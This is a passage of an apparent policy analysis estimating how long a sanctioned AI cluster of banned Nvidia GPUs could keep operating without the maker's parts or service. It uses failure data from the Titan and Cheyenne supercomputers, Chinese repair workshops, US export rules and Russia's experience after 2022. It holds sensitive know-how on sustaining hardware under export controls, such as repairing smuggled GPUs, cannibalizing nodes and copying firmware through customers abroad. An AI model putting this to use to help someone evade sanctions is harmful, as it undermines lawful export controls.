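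But the total is low partly because Oak Ridge removed thousands of GPUs before they could fail. The replacements also ended the peak in failures, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted without them. Silver sulfide would have kept forming in the remaining cards, and the rate could have climbed above 12 a day before it fell. Twenty-three percent is best read as a rate that a common-cause defect can reach for some months, not a forecast for a year.

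### What the survival studies measured

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) published the records of Titan's GPUs, and statisticians have analysed those records several times since. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. It leaves out the newer ones, few of which had failed.

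Among the older GPUs, 3,093 had a double-bit error and 1,127 lost their connection to the node's ordinary processor, for a total of 4,220 recorded failures, or 22 percent. Both were typical signs of the failing resistor. Both kinds of failure peaked after about three and a half years of use. Double-bit errors peaked again later, possibly for a different reason.

A GPU's position in its cabinet affected how long it lasted, because some positions were hotter. Titan had 200 cabinets, each with three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. In one set of readings, GPUs in the top cage were on average more than 10°F (about 6°C) hotter than those in the bottom cage. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026), a reanalysis with a neural network, again found lower survival in the top cage. An owner who can't replace GPUs could improve the cooling or leave the hottest positions empty.

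The other 15,099 older GPUs had no recorded failure. Some were still working when Oak Ridge retired Titan in August 2019, and others had left the machine earlier. Statisticians call such records *censored* because they give only a minimum lifetime for each GPU.

Survival analysis can handle censored records. The usual method calculates, at each failure, the share of units still under observation that survived, then multiplies these shares together. A GPU that leaves observation early counts until the day it leaves. This gives the right answer if the units that leave are as likely to fail as those that stay.

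Titan's GPUs were not removed at random. Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 of them by July 2017, but the records for the older GPUs show only 4,220 failures, so about 5,300 or more must have been removed without a recorded failure. These were replaced because Nvidia's model predicted that they were likely to fail. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (Diamond and Gilbert, 2026) examines replacement decisions at 14,344 GPU positions and finds that a GPU was more likely to be replaced if others near it had recently failed or been replaced.

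A small example shows how large an error this can cause. Suppose that 20 of 100 GPUs have a defect that will make them fail in their fourth year. If the owner leaves all 100 in place, 80 percent survive. If the owner finds and removes 15 of the defective ones at the end of the third year, five of the remaining 85 fail, and the usual method gives a survival rate of 94 percent.

A study can correct part of this bias by comparing only GPUs of similar age in similar positions, because age and position guided many of the removals. Min and colleagues include position in their model. But past failures also guided the removals, and a GPU's position only partly determined how hot it ran.

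The raw counts give a wide range for the share of Titan's original GPUs that would have lasted until mid-2017 without early replacement. The share would have been 49 percent if every GPU that Oak Ridge replaced was about to fail, and more than three-quarters if none of those removed early would have failed by then.

### Why Titan says little about life without the maker

People often cite Titan as evidence that GPUs last. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* points out that over 95 percent of the GPUs in Titan's coolest cage survived for three years. This is good evidence against the claim that data centre GPUs last three years at most, but weaker evidence about longer periods, because Titan's failures peaked just after three years and the figure covers only the best-cooled third of the machine. Early replacement also affects the survival curves for later years, and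 Goedecke admits not checking how the Titan study handled this.

The larger problem is that Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework, the first two on their mechanical assembly and the third on their circuit boards. Cray's solder repair was probably one of the first two. An owner cut off from Cray and Nvidia would have had to do all three alone.

The resistor failures would have been a serious problem for an owner denied spare parts and servicing. Cannibalizing nodes would not have helped much, because each node had only one GPU and the GPUs were the parts failing. The owner would also have lacked Nvidia's predictions and the 9,500 replacements.

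A good workshop might have saved some of the cards. Resistors are cheap, and an owner with thousands of dead GPUs would have a strong reason to try soldering in new resistors. Zimmer and colleagues say that the part could not be repaired easily, but they were writing for a laboratory that could get new cards. Diagnosing the fault might have been harder than repairing it, since the diagnosis took more than a year even with Nvidia and Cray involved.

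Titan offers some evidence that the chips themselves are durable. The known defect was outside the chip, and more than 9,000 of the older GPUs were still in the machine after about four years. But a sanctioned owner would also need the board around the chip to last as long.

### How the failures affected large jobs

Oak Ridge's main performance figures barely showed the problem. Titan was available 97 percent of the time in both 2015 and 2016, and researchers used a record amount of computing time in 2016. But the share of that time spent on large jobs, which use at least a fifth of the nodes, fell from 64 to 59 percent. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *2017 OLCF Operational Assessment* (2019) reports that overall availability rose to 98 percent in 2017, even though component reliability was still deteriorating. A machine counts as available when it is open to users, even if a large job cannot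 run for a day without a failure.

Some users split their work into smaller jobs to avoid bad GPUs, which helped raise the number of jobs to 4.7 million in 2016, compared with 2.8 million in 2017. Others reserved one or two spare nodes so that a job could restart automatically after a failure. Among jobs on 10,000 nodes or more, the share that used GPUs fell from 59 percent in 2015 to 42 percent in 2016, a drop that Wang and colleagues attribute to the unreliable GPUs. The share rose to 78 percent in 2017, after most of the replacements.

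The share of Titan's jobs that failed dropped from 19 to 14 percent in 2016. But about 60 percent of its jobs used a single node, so the average over all jobs is almost no guide to how often the largest ones failed.

### Giving large jobs the most reliable GPUs

Half of Titan's GPUs were new by July 2017, but technicians had put them wherever an old one was likely to fail. Large jobs therefore ran on a random mixture of old and new GPUs and kept failing. Zimmer and colleagues calculated how a larger share of new GPUs would help a job on 4,000 nodes. They assumed one failure a day among the 9,500 new GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 old ones. A job fails if any of its GPUs fails, so the GPUs' failure rates add up. The last column of the table follows from the mean time between failures, assuming constant failure rates.

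| New GPUs | Old GPUs | Mean time between failures | Chance of 24 hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 11.0 hours | 11% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 13.8 hours | 18% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 18.5 hours | 27% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 27.9 hours | 42% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 57.0 hours | 66% |

The job runs five times as long between failures on new GPUs as on old ones. Replacing the first 1,000 old GPUs adds less than three hours to the time between failures, while replacing the last 1,000 adds 29 hours, because a few bad GPUs are enough to make the whole job fail.

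The assumed failure rates are round numbers for illustration, equivalent to about 4 percent a year for the new GPUs and 20 percent for the old. Titan's actual rate in its early years was far below 4 percent, so the real advantage of the new GPUs may have been larger.

Oak Ridge considered moving the GPUs, but old ones would have failed even faster in hotter positions, and moving thousands of them was impractical. Instead, it changed the software that assigns jobs to nodes. Oak Ridge put the nodes with new GPUs at the top of the software's list, where large jobs usually got their nodes, while jobs of about 16 nodes or fewer got theirs from the bottom.

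In simulations, combining this with sending jobs that didn't need GPUs to nodes with old GPUs gave large jobs a third more hours on new GPUs. A job's nodes could then be further apart, which can slow the traffic between them, but tests with seven programs on 4,096 and 8,192 nodes found little slowdown.

Titan began using the new order in July 2017, according to a 2018 paper. Before the change, large jobs accounted for about 55 percent of the failures from double-bit errors. Their share fell below 45 percent from August to November 2017 and to 32 percent in the first three months of 2018. It jumped in three other months, when users ran many very large jobs. Changes in what users ran could also explain part of the improvement.

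This method moves GPU failures to small jobs, which lose less work when they stop, but it does not prevent any failures. It also helps less as the large job takes up more of the machine. With the same assumed failure rates, a job on 80 percent of Titan would run for about five hours between failures on a random mixture of GPUs and about six if it had all the new ones, while a job on the whole machine would gain nothing. A sanctioned owner could therefore use the method to protect a job on a quarter of the cluster, but not to keep nearly all of the cluster working on one job.

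### Cheyenne's last months

Cheyenne had 4,032 nodes, each with two Intel processors. It began operating in January 2017, and NCAR planned to replace it after five years. Pandemic supply chain disruptions delayed the parts for its successor, so about 20 engineers kept Cheyenne running until the end of 2023, according to NCAR's *HPE SGI ICE XA*.

According to the US government's auction notice for Cheyenne, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, about 1 percent of the computer's nodes (about 40) had failed in the previous six months, mostly because of errors in memory modules. NCAR had left them unrepaired. At that rate, a cluster would lose about 2 percent of its remaining nodes each year and take about 11 years to fall to 80 percent of its original number.

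This low rate is encouraging because the machine was already in its seventh year. But six months is a short period, and engineers had been repairing Cheyenne until it began. Cheyenne also had no GPUs, so the rate is a guide only to the other parts of an AI cluster. An owner who expected to need the machine for longer could probably have rebuilt some of the 40 nodes with memory modules from the others.

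Leaks in Cheyenne's water-cooling system also limited maintenance. Some of the quick disconnects, couplings that let a technician detach a hose without draining the system, had become faulty and sprayed water. NCAR decided that fixing them so close to the end of the machine's life would take more money and running time than it expected to lose to node failures. The leaks help explain why broken nodes went unrepaired even though Cheyenne had a staff of engineers.

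Cooling problems had also destroyed two network switches by June 2023. NCAR's *Degraded Cheyenne network performance requiring near-term maintenance* (2023) warned users that more jobs than usual would fail, especially large ones, and advised them to postpone large jobs if they could. For jobs on 250 nodes or fewer, about 6 percent of the machine, users could reduce the risk by requesting nodes in a single rack. The vendor could not start replacing the switches for at least three weeks, and the machine would have to be shut down for the three to five days the work required.

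Two broken switches interfered with large jobs across a machine of 4,032 nodes, whereas losing 40 nodes would have reduced its capacity by only 1 percent. Without the vendor's help, large jobs might have remained unreliable even though almost every processor worked.

### Parts other than processors

The worst hardware problems on both machines began in solder, resistors, water couplings and switches, not in the processor chips. Such parts cost little compared with the processors they support, so an owner stockpiling spares can easily overlook them. Their failures do the most damage when every node contains the same flawed part, like Titan's resistors, or when many nodes share one part, like Cheyenne's switches.

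Some of these parts would be fairly easy to replace under sanctions. Many companies make couplings and resistors, and a competent workshop could adapt a coupling that didn't quite fit. Custom parts would be harder to replace. The auction notice warned buyers that much of Cheyenne's equipment was specific to SGI, a company that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had bought before the machine entered service. Fast network equipment may be the hardest to replace after the GPUs. Cheyenne's network used technology from Mellanox, which Nvidia has since bought, so an AI cluster cut off from Nvidia could lose its source of both GPUs and switches at once.

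## AI processors and servers already running without the maker's support

Chinese owners of banned Nvidia GPUs can't turn to the maker for help, as the operators of Titan and Cheyenne could, so they take broken ones to independent workshops. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes this trade. The workshops mostly repair H100s and A100s. Washington banned the export of both to China in September 2022, more than two years after the A100 went on sale but before the H100 did. Some of the A100s in China were therefore imported legally, while the H100s were almost certainly smuggled.

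### The repair trade in China

Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen small companies offered AI chip repairs. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. The firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 percent of a GPU's original price.

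The larger firm could handle a year's failures from the earlier example's 8,000-GPU cluster, 400 GPUs in all, in less than a month. At the firm's highest price, repairing all 400 would cost about $1.1 million. Buying 400 new H100s would cost at least $10 million at the prices in *Datacenter GPU Repair*, an advertisement from Ensei, a Hong Kong company that repairs H100s and H200s in Japan. Ensei has a reason to quote high prices for new GPUs, but repair would still be far cheaper at half those prices. The share of GPUs that can be repaired matters more than the price, but neither Shenzhen firm said what share of the GPUs it received it had fixed.

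Owners who had lost Nvidia's support could also still buy new Nvidia chips. Traders told Reuters in 2025 that a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan in China. Leong (2026) reported in November, in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*, that procurement records showed a Chinese university with close ties to military research had acquired restricted H200s.

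### How long the repairers think GPUs last

People in the industry told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on workload and maintenance. If that were the average for all GPUs, 20 to 50 percent would need repair each year, well above even the high estimate of 9 percent from Meta's Llama 3 run.

Repairers, however, see only the GPUs that break. In July 2025 the oldest A100s were about five years old, and the H100 had been on sale for less than three years. Most of the broken GPUs in a workshop would therefore have been less than five years old even if 97 percent of all GPUs survived each year. Also, a GPU that needs a new connector hasn't reached the end of its life.

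The size of the repair trade suggests a lower rate too. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that 290,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled by the end of 2025. If 20 percent of those GPUs needed repair each year, there would be 58,000 repairs, and about ten of the dozen firms would have to be as large as the biggest one to handle them. At a failure rate of 3 percent, 8,700 GPUs would break each year, close to the 8,400 that the two Shenzhen firms said they could repair between them. The match is partly luck, because the stock could be five times larger and some owners may repair their own GPUs or leave them broken. A rate above 20 percent is unlikely, but the comparison is too rough to distinguish 3 percent from 9.

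Reuters' sources also said that failure rates were rising among GPUs that had run around the clock for years. These GPUs could be starting to wear out, which the records from newer clusters are too short to show. But workshops would also see more broken GPUs if the failure rate stayed constant while the number of GPUs in China grew. No operator seems to have published failure counts for a cluster denied parts and servicing, so nobody outside the trade can tell which explanation is right.

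### What an independent workshop can mend

The Chinese firms test software, repair fans, diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. Ensei lists specific faults it repairs, including burnt-out power circuits, severed copper tracks on the board, bent connector pins and solder joints cracked by repeated heating and cooling. It turns away GPUs with severe corrosion or a cracked substrate, the base layer of the package that holds the chip.

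Memory is the hardest item on either list. An AI processor's high-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, connected to it by a thin piece of silicon called an interposer (An and Zhao, 2026, *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*). According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, each stack of a recent type needs over 1,000 wires to the processor, too many to fit on an ordinary circuit board. A technician can heat the board and lift off the whole package, but replacing one stack means redoing the tiny connections inside the package. Ensei advertises replacement of individual stacks but gives no success rate, and its claim needs better evidence.

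| Fault | What the repair needs | Can a workshop do it without Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, connector or broken track | common parts, fine soldering | yes |
| Power circuit on the board | new or salvaged components | yes |
| Cracked solder under the package | removing the package and soldering it back | yes, with the right equipment |
| Failed memory stack | work inside the package, or another package | doubtful |
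| Dead processor or cracked package | another package | only with a donor GPU |

Salvaged GPUs also supply spare parts. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware channel, found Chinese shops that take chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs. Some shops build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. Adding memory is easier on a gaming card, whose memory chips sit separately on the board. One repairer considered it a minor job to remove a GPU from its board and replace its solder balls, the tiny contacts that connect the two.

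This skill lets an owner reuse the working parts of failed GPUs. Suppose 100 GPUs have failed, 60 because of their boards and 40 because of the processor or its memory, which share a package. Moving 40 good packages from bad boards to good ones would produce 40 working GPUs without new parts. Parts from the leftover boards might repair some of the 20 GPUs that still have bad boards. Actual results would be worse, since some transfers would fail and repaired GPUs may not last as long. Ensei guarantees its repairs for only 90 days.

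### Warranties, diagnostics and firmware

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that proves defective during its warranty, which normally lasts three years. Owners of banned GPUs in China get no replacement. Owners elsewhere can face a similar problem after the warranty ends, and Ensei offers them its services too, so demand for independent repair doesn't come only from sanctions.

Nvidia's support also includes tests that distinguish a broken GPU from a faulty server. A GPU qualifies for return based on the results of Nvidia's Field Diagnostic tool, according to the company's *RMA Policy*. For some suspected hardware faults, Nvidia's *GPU Debug Guidelines* tell the operator to contact the hardware vendor, which has its own diagnostic process. A workshop with many servers can do other checks without outside help. Nvidia's *RMA Process* asks customers to reseat a suspect GPU, try a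 working one in its place, and test the suspect one in a different server.

GPUs can also repair some memory faults themselves. Since the A100 generation, a GPU can permanently replace up to 512 failing rows of memory with spare rows, according to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*. This needs only a reset. Nvidia accepts a GPU for return once its tool confirms that this process has failed, for example because eight rows with uncorrectable errors have already been replaced in one memory bank. A GPU at that limit may still be usable for smaller jobs.

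Firmware, the software stored on the hardware, can determine whether a GPU seems to work. In one of Dell's eight-GPU servers, GPUs sometimes disappear from the system because of poor signals in the chips that relay data to them. Dell's *PowerEdge:XE9680*, a support notice last changed in May 2026, offers new firmware that helps prevent this. An owner who doesn't know about the update could think a working GPU has failed. The notice lists the firmware version for the H100 and H200, but only "TBD" for the H800 and H20, two models that Nvidia designed for China, so even lawful Chinese buyers could have to wait for a fix.

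Firmware and drivers are files, so a single friendly customer abroad can copy them for every operator that has been cut off. Nvidia also posts its ordinary drivers for public download. Losing software support would do the most harm where a server has to check a licence with the maker, or where a fault is so specific to banned models that nobody writes a fix.

Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The company wants customers to buy authorised products and lawmakers to believe that smuggling is pointless. But owners who pay thousands of dollars to have a GPU repaired evidently think it is practical and worthwhile to keep using it.

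### What US rules allow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, treats smuggled and lawfully exported chips very differently. General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *Part 736*, forbids anyone to use, store, transport "or otherwise service" a controlled item if they know that its export broke the rules, and no exception applies. The United States can't easily enforce this against a workshop in Shenzhen, where such repairs are legal, but it could punish Nvidia or a repairer with business in America.

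Some AI chips can now be exported to China lawfully. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed officials to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets suppliers send replacement parts for lawfully exported equipment without a new licence, and *Part 740* keeps that exception available for controlled AI chips in China.

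The conditions make it hard for an owner to prepare for a later cutoff. Suppliers may send only one part for each part that fails, and the failed part must be destroyed or returned, so the owner can't keep it for components. Suppliers can't use the exception to build a stock of spares abroad, although they may refill a stock that an earlier authorisation allowed. They also can't use it to replace an entire piece of equipment that has worn out from normal use.

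Reuters stated that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. That is therefore more accurate for smuggled H100s than for A100s that arrived before the ban, since the owners of those A100s might qualify for parts under the exception.

The rules are stricter for supercomputers. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for many kinds of chips, computers and components if the exporter knows they will help maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. The licence exception for servicing doesn't apply, and officials normally start from a presumption of denial. A few thousand H100s in one hall would probably count as a supercomputer, so their owner could be unable to get even ordinary server parts legally. For Russia and Iran, the servicing exception is unavailable unless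 the sanctions rules for that country specifically allow it.

A new rule also makes it harder to replace lost GPUs by renting others abroad. BIS (2026) announced it in November to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s.

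### Russian servers after 2022

Evidence about the other equipment in a data centre comes from Russia. IBM, Cisco and HPE announced in 2022 that they would leave the country. Rostelecom, Russia's largest provider of digital services, stopped developing new data centres for lack of equipment and used what it had to finish those that were nearly ready, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Russia's Rostelecom stops data center development amid equipment shortages*. Fudzilla's *Russia will run out of data storage in two months* reported that the authorities were considering seizing the servers and storage left behind by departing companies.

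The two-month forecast was wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Russian media claims server and storage supply has returned to pre-sanctions levels* repeats later reports of a full recovery but warns that the Russian press may be under political influence. Other evidence supports at least a partial recovery. Russia obtained $1.7 billion of Intel and AMD chips in 2023 with help from China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The Insider found that Russian server companies import components from Taiwan, China and South Korea through shell companies with no website or telephone number. Russia also kept building data centres, and organisations with ties to the government ordered more than half of those built in 2024.

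Russian network operators bought equipment worth tens of millions of dollars from Cisco, Nokia and Ericsson after the war began. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, expected this stockpile to last until the end of 2024 at most. Russian networks still worked after that date, so the operators must have stretched the stock or found other supplies.

Sanctions did more damage where Russia depended on a single manufacturer. The Taiwanese company TSMC made almost all the processors of Russia's two main designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, until it stopped supplying them. Baikal's new server processor never reached mass production, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). In their dependence on one manufacturer, Nvidia's GPUs are more like those processors than like ordinary servers, although smugglers can buy GPUs in many countries and nobody else was selling Baikal's chips.

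The most alarming report about ageing equipment, *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (2026) by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, claims that breakdowns rose sharply over six months and affected about 20 percent of Russian commercial data centres. The agency has an interest in showing that sanctions work, attributes the 20 percent figure to unnamed market participants, and does not say how many failures occurred. But the details are plausible. The failing equipment is backup batteries, diesel generators and cooling systems that are 10 to 15 years old, so owners installed it well before 2022 and have probably kept it longer than they wanted to.

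Sanctions are only one reason they did so. The same agency reports that many companies lack the money to modernise. In June, TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026) reported that Russia had suspended 38 data centre projects, worth about €2 billion, because of high borrowing costs and an electricity shortage.

There seems to be no public count of how many servers Russian owners have stripped for parts or how many nodes the country's supercomputers have lost. Russia's experience is therefore better evidence that ordinary server parts get through sanctions than of how fast servers fail without spare parts. The Ukrainian agency reports that Chinese and Russian replacements are often less reliable and not always compatible with older power and cooling systems.

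## How long a sanctioned AI cluster could keep operating at scale

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that gets no more parts or service could probably keep 80 percent of them working together on one job for two to six years, and half of them for four to twelve years. The second range is much less certain, because public records of large GPU clusters cover seven years at most.

### The assumptions

Suppose the cluster has 12,500 nodes with eight GPUs each, and everything works on the day the maker stops sending parts, engineers and software. Nothing gets past the sanctions afterwards.

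| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent GPU failures | 3, 6 or 9 percent a year | inferred from failure counts in clusters under repair |
| The same, with a common-cause defect | 23 percent a year | measured on Titan at its peak, guessed for longer than some months |
| Effect of age on the failure rate | none | guessed |
| Swapping GPUs between nodes | always possible and harmless | guessed |
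| Other parts | last at least as long as the GPUs | inferred for network cards, links and power supplies, guessed for cooling |
| Interruptions of a large job | one per 50,000 GPU-hours | measured by Meta over 54 days |
| Reserve that a large job needs | 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than it uses | inferred from a simulated 800-GPU job |

The main example uses a GPU loss rate of 6 percent, double the central estimate for clusters that still get repairs, because an owner without the maker's diagnostic tools and software fixes would probably lose some GPUs that the maker could have saved. Meta's Llama 3 training run would also imply a 6 percent rate if every faulty GPU had needed replacing.

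### How fast the GPUs run out

| Failures per year | 80% of GPUs left, free swapping | 50% left, free swapping | 80% of nodes intact, no swapping | 50% intact, no swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.4 years | 23 years | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| 6% | 3.7 years | 12 years | under 6 months | 1.4 years |
| 9% | 2.5 years | 7.7 years | under 4 months | 12 months |
| 23% | 1.0 year | 3.0 years | 6 weeks | under 5 months |

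Moving working GPUs out of broken nodes to repair others makes the largest difference. If 6 percent of GPUs fail each year, a node that needs all eight of its GPUs fails at a rate of 48 percent a year, so a fifth of the nodes are incomplete within six months even though 97 percent of the GPUs still work. Only about 24 full-time technicians could make all 6,000 swaps in the first year if each took 7.2 hours, the US Air Force's figure for a cannibalization.

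Spare GPUs equal to 5 percent of the cluster would cover failures for about ten months if 6 percent of GPUs failed each year, 20 months at a rate of 3 percent, and less than three months at 23 percent.

Chance has little effect on the yearly number of failures in a cluster this large. If failures are independent and average 6,000 a year, the actual number will usually be between 5,850 and 6,150. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the failure rate and whether it stays constant.

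The longest times in the table are unreliable because they rest on the assumption that a GPU in its fifteenth year is as likely to survive another year as a new one. If the failure rate instead rises steadily with age, a cluster that loses 3 percent of its GPUs in the first year falls to 80 percent after 2.7 years rather than 7.4, and to half after 4.8 years rather than 23. Real GPUs may not age that quickly. Goedecke mentions an online comment about a GPU cluster that had fewer than 20 percent failures in six years, whereas two-thirds of its GPUs would have failed at the rate assumed here. But a single anonymous comment can't rule out faster ageing.

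### Total computing power and the largest job

The cluster's total computing power depends on how many of its GPUs work. The largest single job can never use all of them, because some must be kept as spares to replace those that fail. Operators normally replenish these spares with repaired or new nodes, but a sanctioned owner has to take them from the cluster's remaining working GPUs.

To run a job on 80,000 GPUs, the owner needs 84,000 working GPUs with a 5 percent reserve, or 96,000 with a 20 percent reserve. If 6 percent fail each year, the cluster drops below 84,000 after 2.9 years and below 96,000 after eight months. The size of the reserve depends mainly on how quickly a stopped GPU returns to service. Cui and colleagues found that GPU nodes on the Delta supercomputer were available 99.5 percent of the time, and that raising this to 99.9 percent would cut the reserve to a quarter of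 its size. GPUs in reserve can run small, interruptible tasks.

Network damage would shrink a cluster's largest training job but might not stop it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train one large model together, which would be a problem for inspectors looking for hidden training runs. The same method would also help an owner whose central switches had failed, since the cluster could continue as about 20 such groups, though probably more slowly.

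### Saving progress between interruptions

Large training runs survive interruptions by checkpointing, which means copying the state of the run to storage at intervals. After a fault, the software loads the latest copy onto working GPUs and repeats the work done since that copy was saved. Saving more often reduces the work to be repeated but takes more time away from training.

If each save takes time c, the interval between saves is t, and there are f interruptions an hour, Epoch AI gives the share of time lost as:

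c/t + f × t/2

A training job loses the least time to saving its progress and redoing lost work when the interval between saves is the square root of 2c/f, where c is the time each save takes and f is the rate of interruptions. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted about every three hours, and Epoch AI estimates that each save takes about 2.4 seconds. The best interval is then about four minutes, and the job loses 2.1 percent of its time. With the same save time, a job on 100,000 GPUs that is interrupted every half hour should save about every minute and a half, and it loses 5 percent.

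This formula leaves out restarts, which take more time at this size. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's GPUs would need about five minutes to read the saved state back from storage, so two restarts an hour would take about ten minutes. The table below includes restart time and still assumes each save takes 2.4 seconds.

| Interruptions per hour | Useful time, 5-minute restarts | Useful time, 1-minute restarts |
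|---|---|---|
| 2 (100,000 GPUs at Meta's rate) | 82% | 92% |
| 4 | 71% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 77% |
| 20 | 34% | 66% |

If age and missing software fixes made interruptions five times as frequent, a job on all 100,000 GPUs would do useful work only half the time. Two separate jobs on 50,000 GPUs each would do useful work 66 percent of the time, because an interruption in one doesn't stop the other. Splitting the cluster this way therefore raises its total output but rules out jobs that need more than 50,000 GPUs.

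Operators can save and restart faster by keeping copies of the model's state in the memory of other chips, as Google DeepMind has described doing for its Gemini models. Epoch AI calculates that sending the state to four other GPUs would take about a third of a second. A power cut would erase all the copies in memory at once, so operators would still need to keep some on ordinary storage.

Epoch AI concludes from this analysis that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs. That holds for an owner who can replace a failed node within days. If the owner were denied spare parts and servicing, interruptions alone still wouldn't stop large jobs, but the number of working GPUs would keep falling.

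### What could stop the cluster sooner

A failure in shared equipment can stop a whole cluster, whereas GPUs fail one at a time. GPU errors caused none of Delta's eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Network problems caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. All eight were temporary because the operators could get whatever they needed to restart the machine.

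**Switches and optical links** fail too rarely to limit how long the cluster can operate at scale, if Alibaba's annual failure rates of 0.6 to 0.7 percent apply. If 6 percent of GPUs fail each year, the owner retires about 750 nodes in the first year and can reuse their other parts. A smaller cluster also needs fewer switches. Any part that fails less often than the GPUs therefore stays in surplus, provided the owner can move it. If a fifth of the links failed permanently each year, links would become the scarcest part and the cluster would fall to 80 percent in 13 months. The five-year average link life in the earlier 100,000-GPU example would imply that failure rate if it counted only permanent failures, but it probably doesn't.

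**Power supplies** are an even smaller risk. They caused about one interruption per 100 servers a year in Meta's Llama 3 training run, and many companies make them.

**Cooling** is harder to judge without public failure rates, and a cooling fault affects many GPUs together. If a fifth of the cooling capacity failed and the owner couldn't replace it, the cluster would lose as much computing capacity in one day as it would lose in 3.7 years from GPU failures at 6 percent a year. The owner could recover some of that capacity by running all the GPUs more slowly. Pumps and pipes are ordinary industrial products, so the loss would last only if the custom fittings couldn't be copied.

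Swapping matters more in racks with 72 GPUs. At a 6 percent annual failure rate, each rack would have about four GPU failures a year, and without swapping only 80 percent of racks would still be complete after 19 days. If the software needed only 64 working GPUs per rack, about 80 percent of racks would still have that many after a year and a half. Technicians may also be unable to separate GPUs that share a board. If they had to discard two GPUs whenever one failed, the cluster would fall to 80 percent in 1.9 years, half the time it would take if they could discard only the failed one.

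A common-cause defect, a flaw shared by many units, is the most dangerous hardware problem. If GPUs fail at an annual rate of 6 percent for the first year and then, because of a hidden flaw, at Titan's peak rate of 23 percent, the cluster falls to 80 percent of its original GPUs after 1.7 years. Nobody can say how likely this is for a particular GPU model.

**Loss of firmware support** normally causes gradual damage. During the Llama 3 training run, Meta updated drivers and other software about once a day, a few nodes at a time. A sanctioned owner could freeze every node on the same working software version, and a large synchronised job needs matching nodes anyway.

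A sanctioned cluster would be in much greater danger if its GPUs needed regular permission to run. Several of the agreement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches or firmware that stops working without a renewed licence. If future GPUs had such licensing and nobody bypassed it, they would stop working when the licence expired, regardless of the hardware failure rate. H100s and older GPUs already in place would first need physical changes or new firmware, which a sanctioned owner would have no reason to install.

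### Ways to make the GPUs last longer

Heat shortened the life of Titan's GPUs, and Meta's more heavily used research cluster needed more replacements, so running GPUs cooler and at lower power would probably make them last longer. But the cluster would lose speed immediately, while the benefit of fewer failures would build slowly. Suppose lower power makes each GPU 10 percent slower and cuts the failure rate from 6 to 4 percent a year. After about five years, the slower cluster would have enough additional working GPUs to match the faster one's output. It would need almost 12 years to catch up on the total amount of computing done since the cutoff.

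Running the cluster at lower power is therefore a poor choice for an owner who wants to train the best possible model soon. It makes sense for an owner who wants to keep the ability to run a large job later, much as Iran saved its F-14s for important missions.

Keeping some GPUs switched off as spares adds little time. If the owner needs only 80,000 of its 100,000 GPUs at once and keeps the other 20,000 unpowered, the spares last about 4.2 years. Running all 100,000 from the start would keep at least 80,000 working for 3.7 years, and the extra GPUs would do useful work in the meantime. Storage helps more if GPUs wear out with use and don't deteriorate on the shelf.

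Owners can also sort their GPUs by reliability, as Oak Ridge did on Titan, so that large jobs stop less often. When they need to strip nodes for spare parts, they could start with those in the hottest positions, which may slow failures among the rest.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table shows how long the owner can run a job on 80,000 GPUs. It starts from 6 percent failures a year, free swapping and a 5 percent reserve, and changes one input at a time.

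| Change | Time until the job no longer fits |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years |
| 3% failures a year | 5.8 years |
| 9% failures a year | 1.9 years |
| 23% failures a year | 9 months |
| No swapping between nodes | 4 months |
| 20% reserve instead of 5% | 8 months |
| Failure rate rises with age, from 6% in the first year | 1.7 years |
| Extra stock of 5,000 spare GPUs | 3.7 years |
| Workshops repair 40% of failed GPUs | 4.8 years |
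| 2,000 smuggled GPUs a year | 4.6 years |

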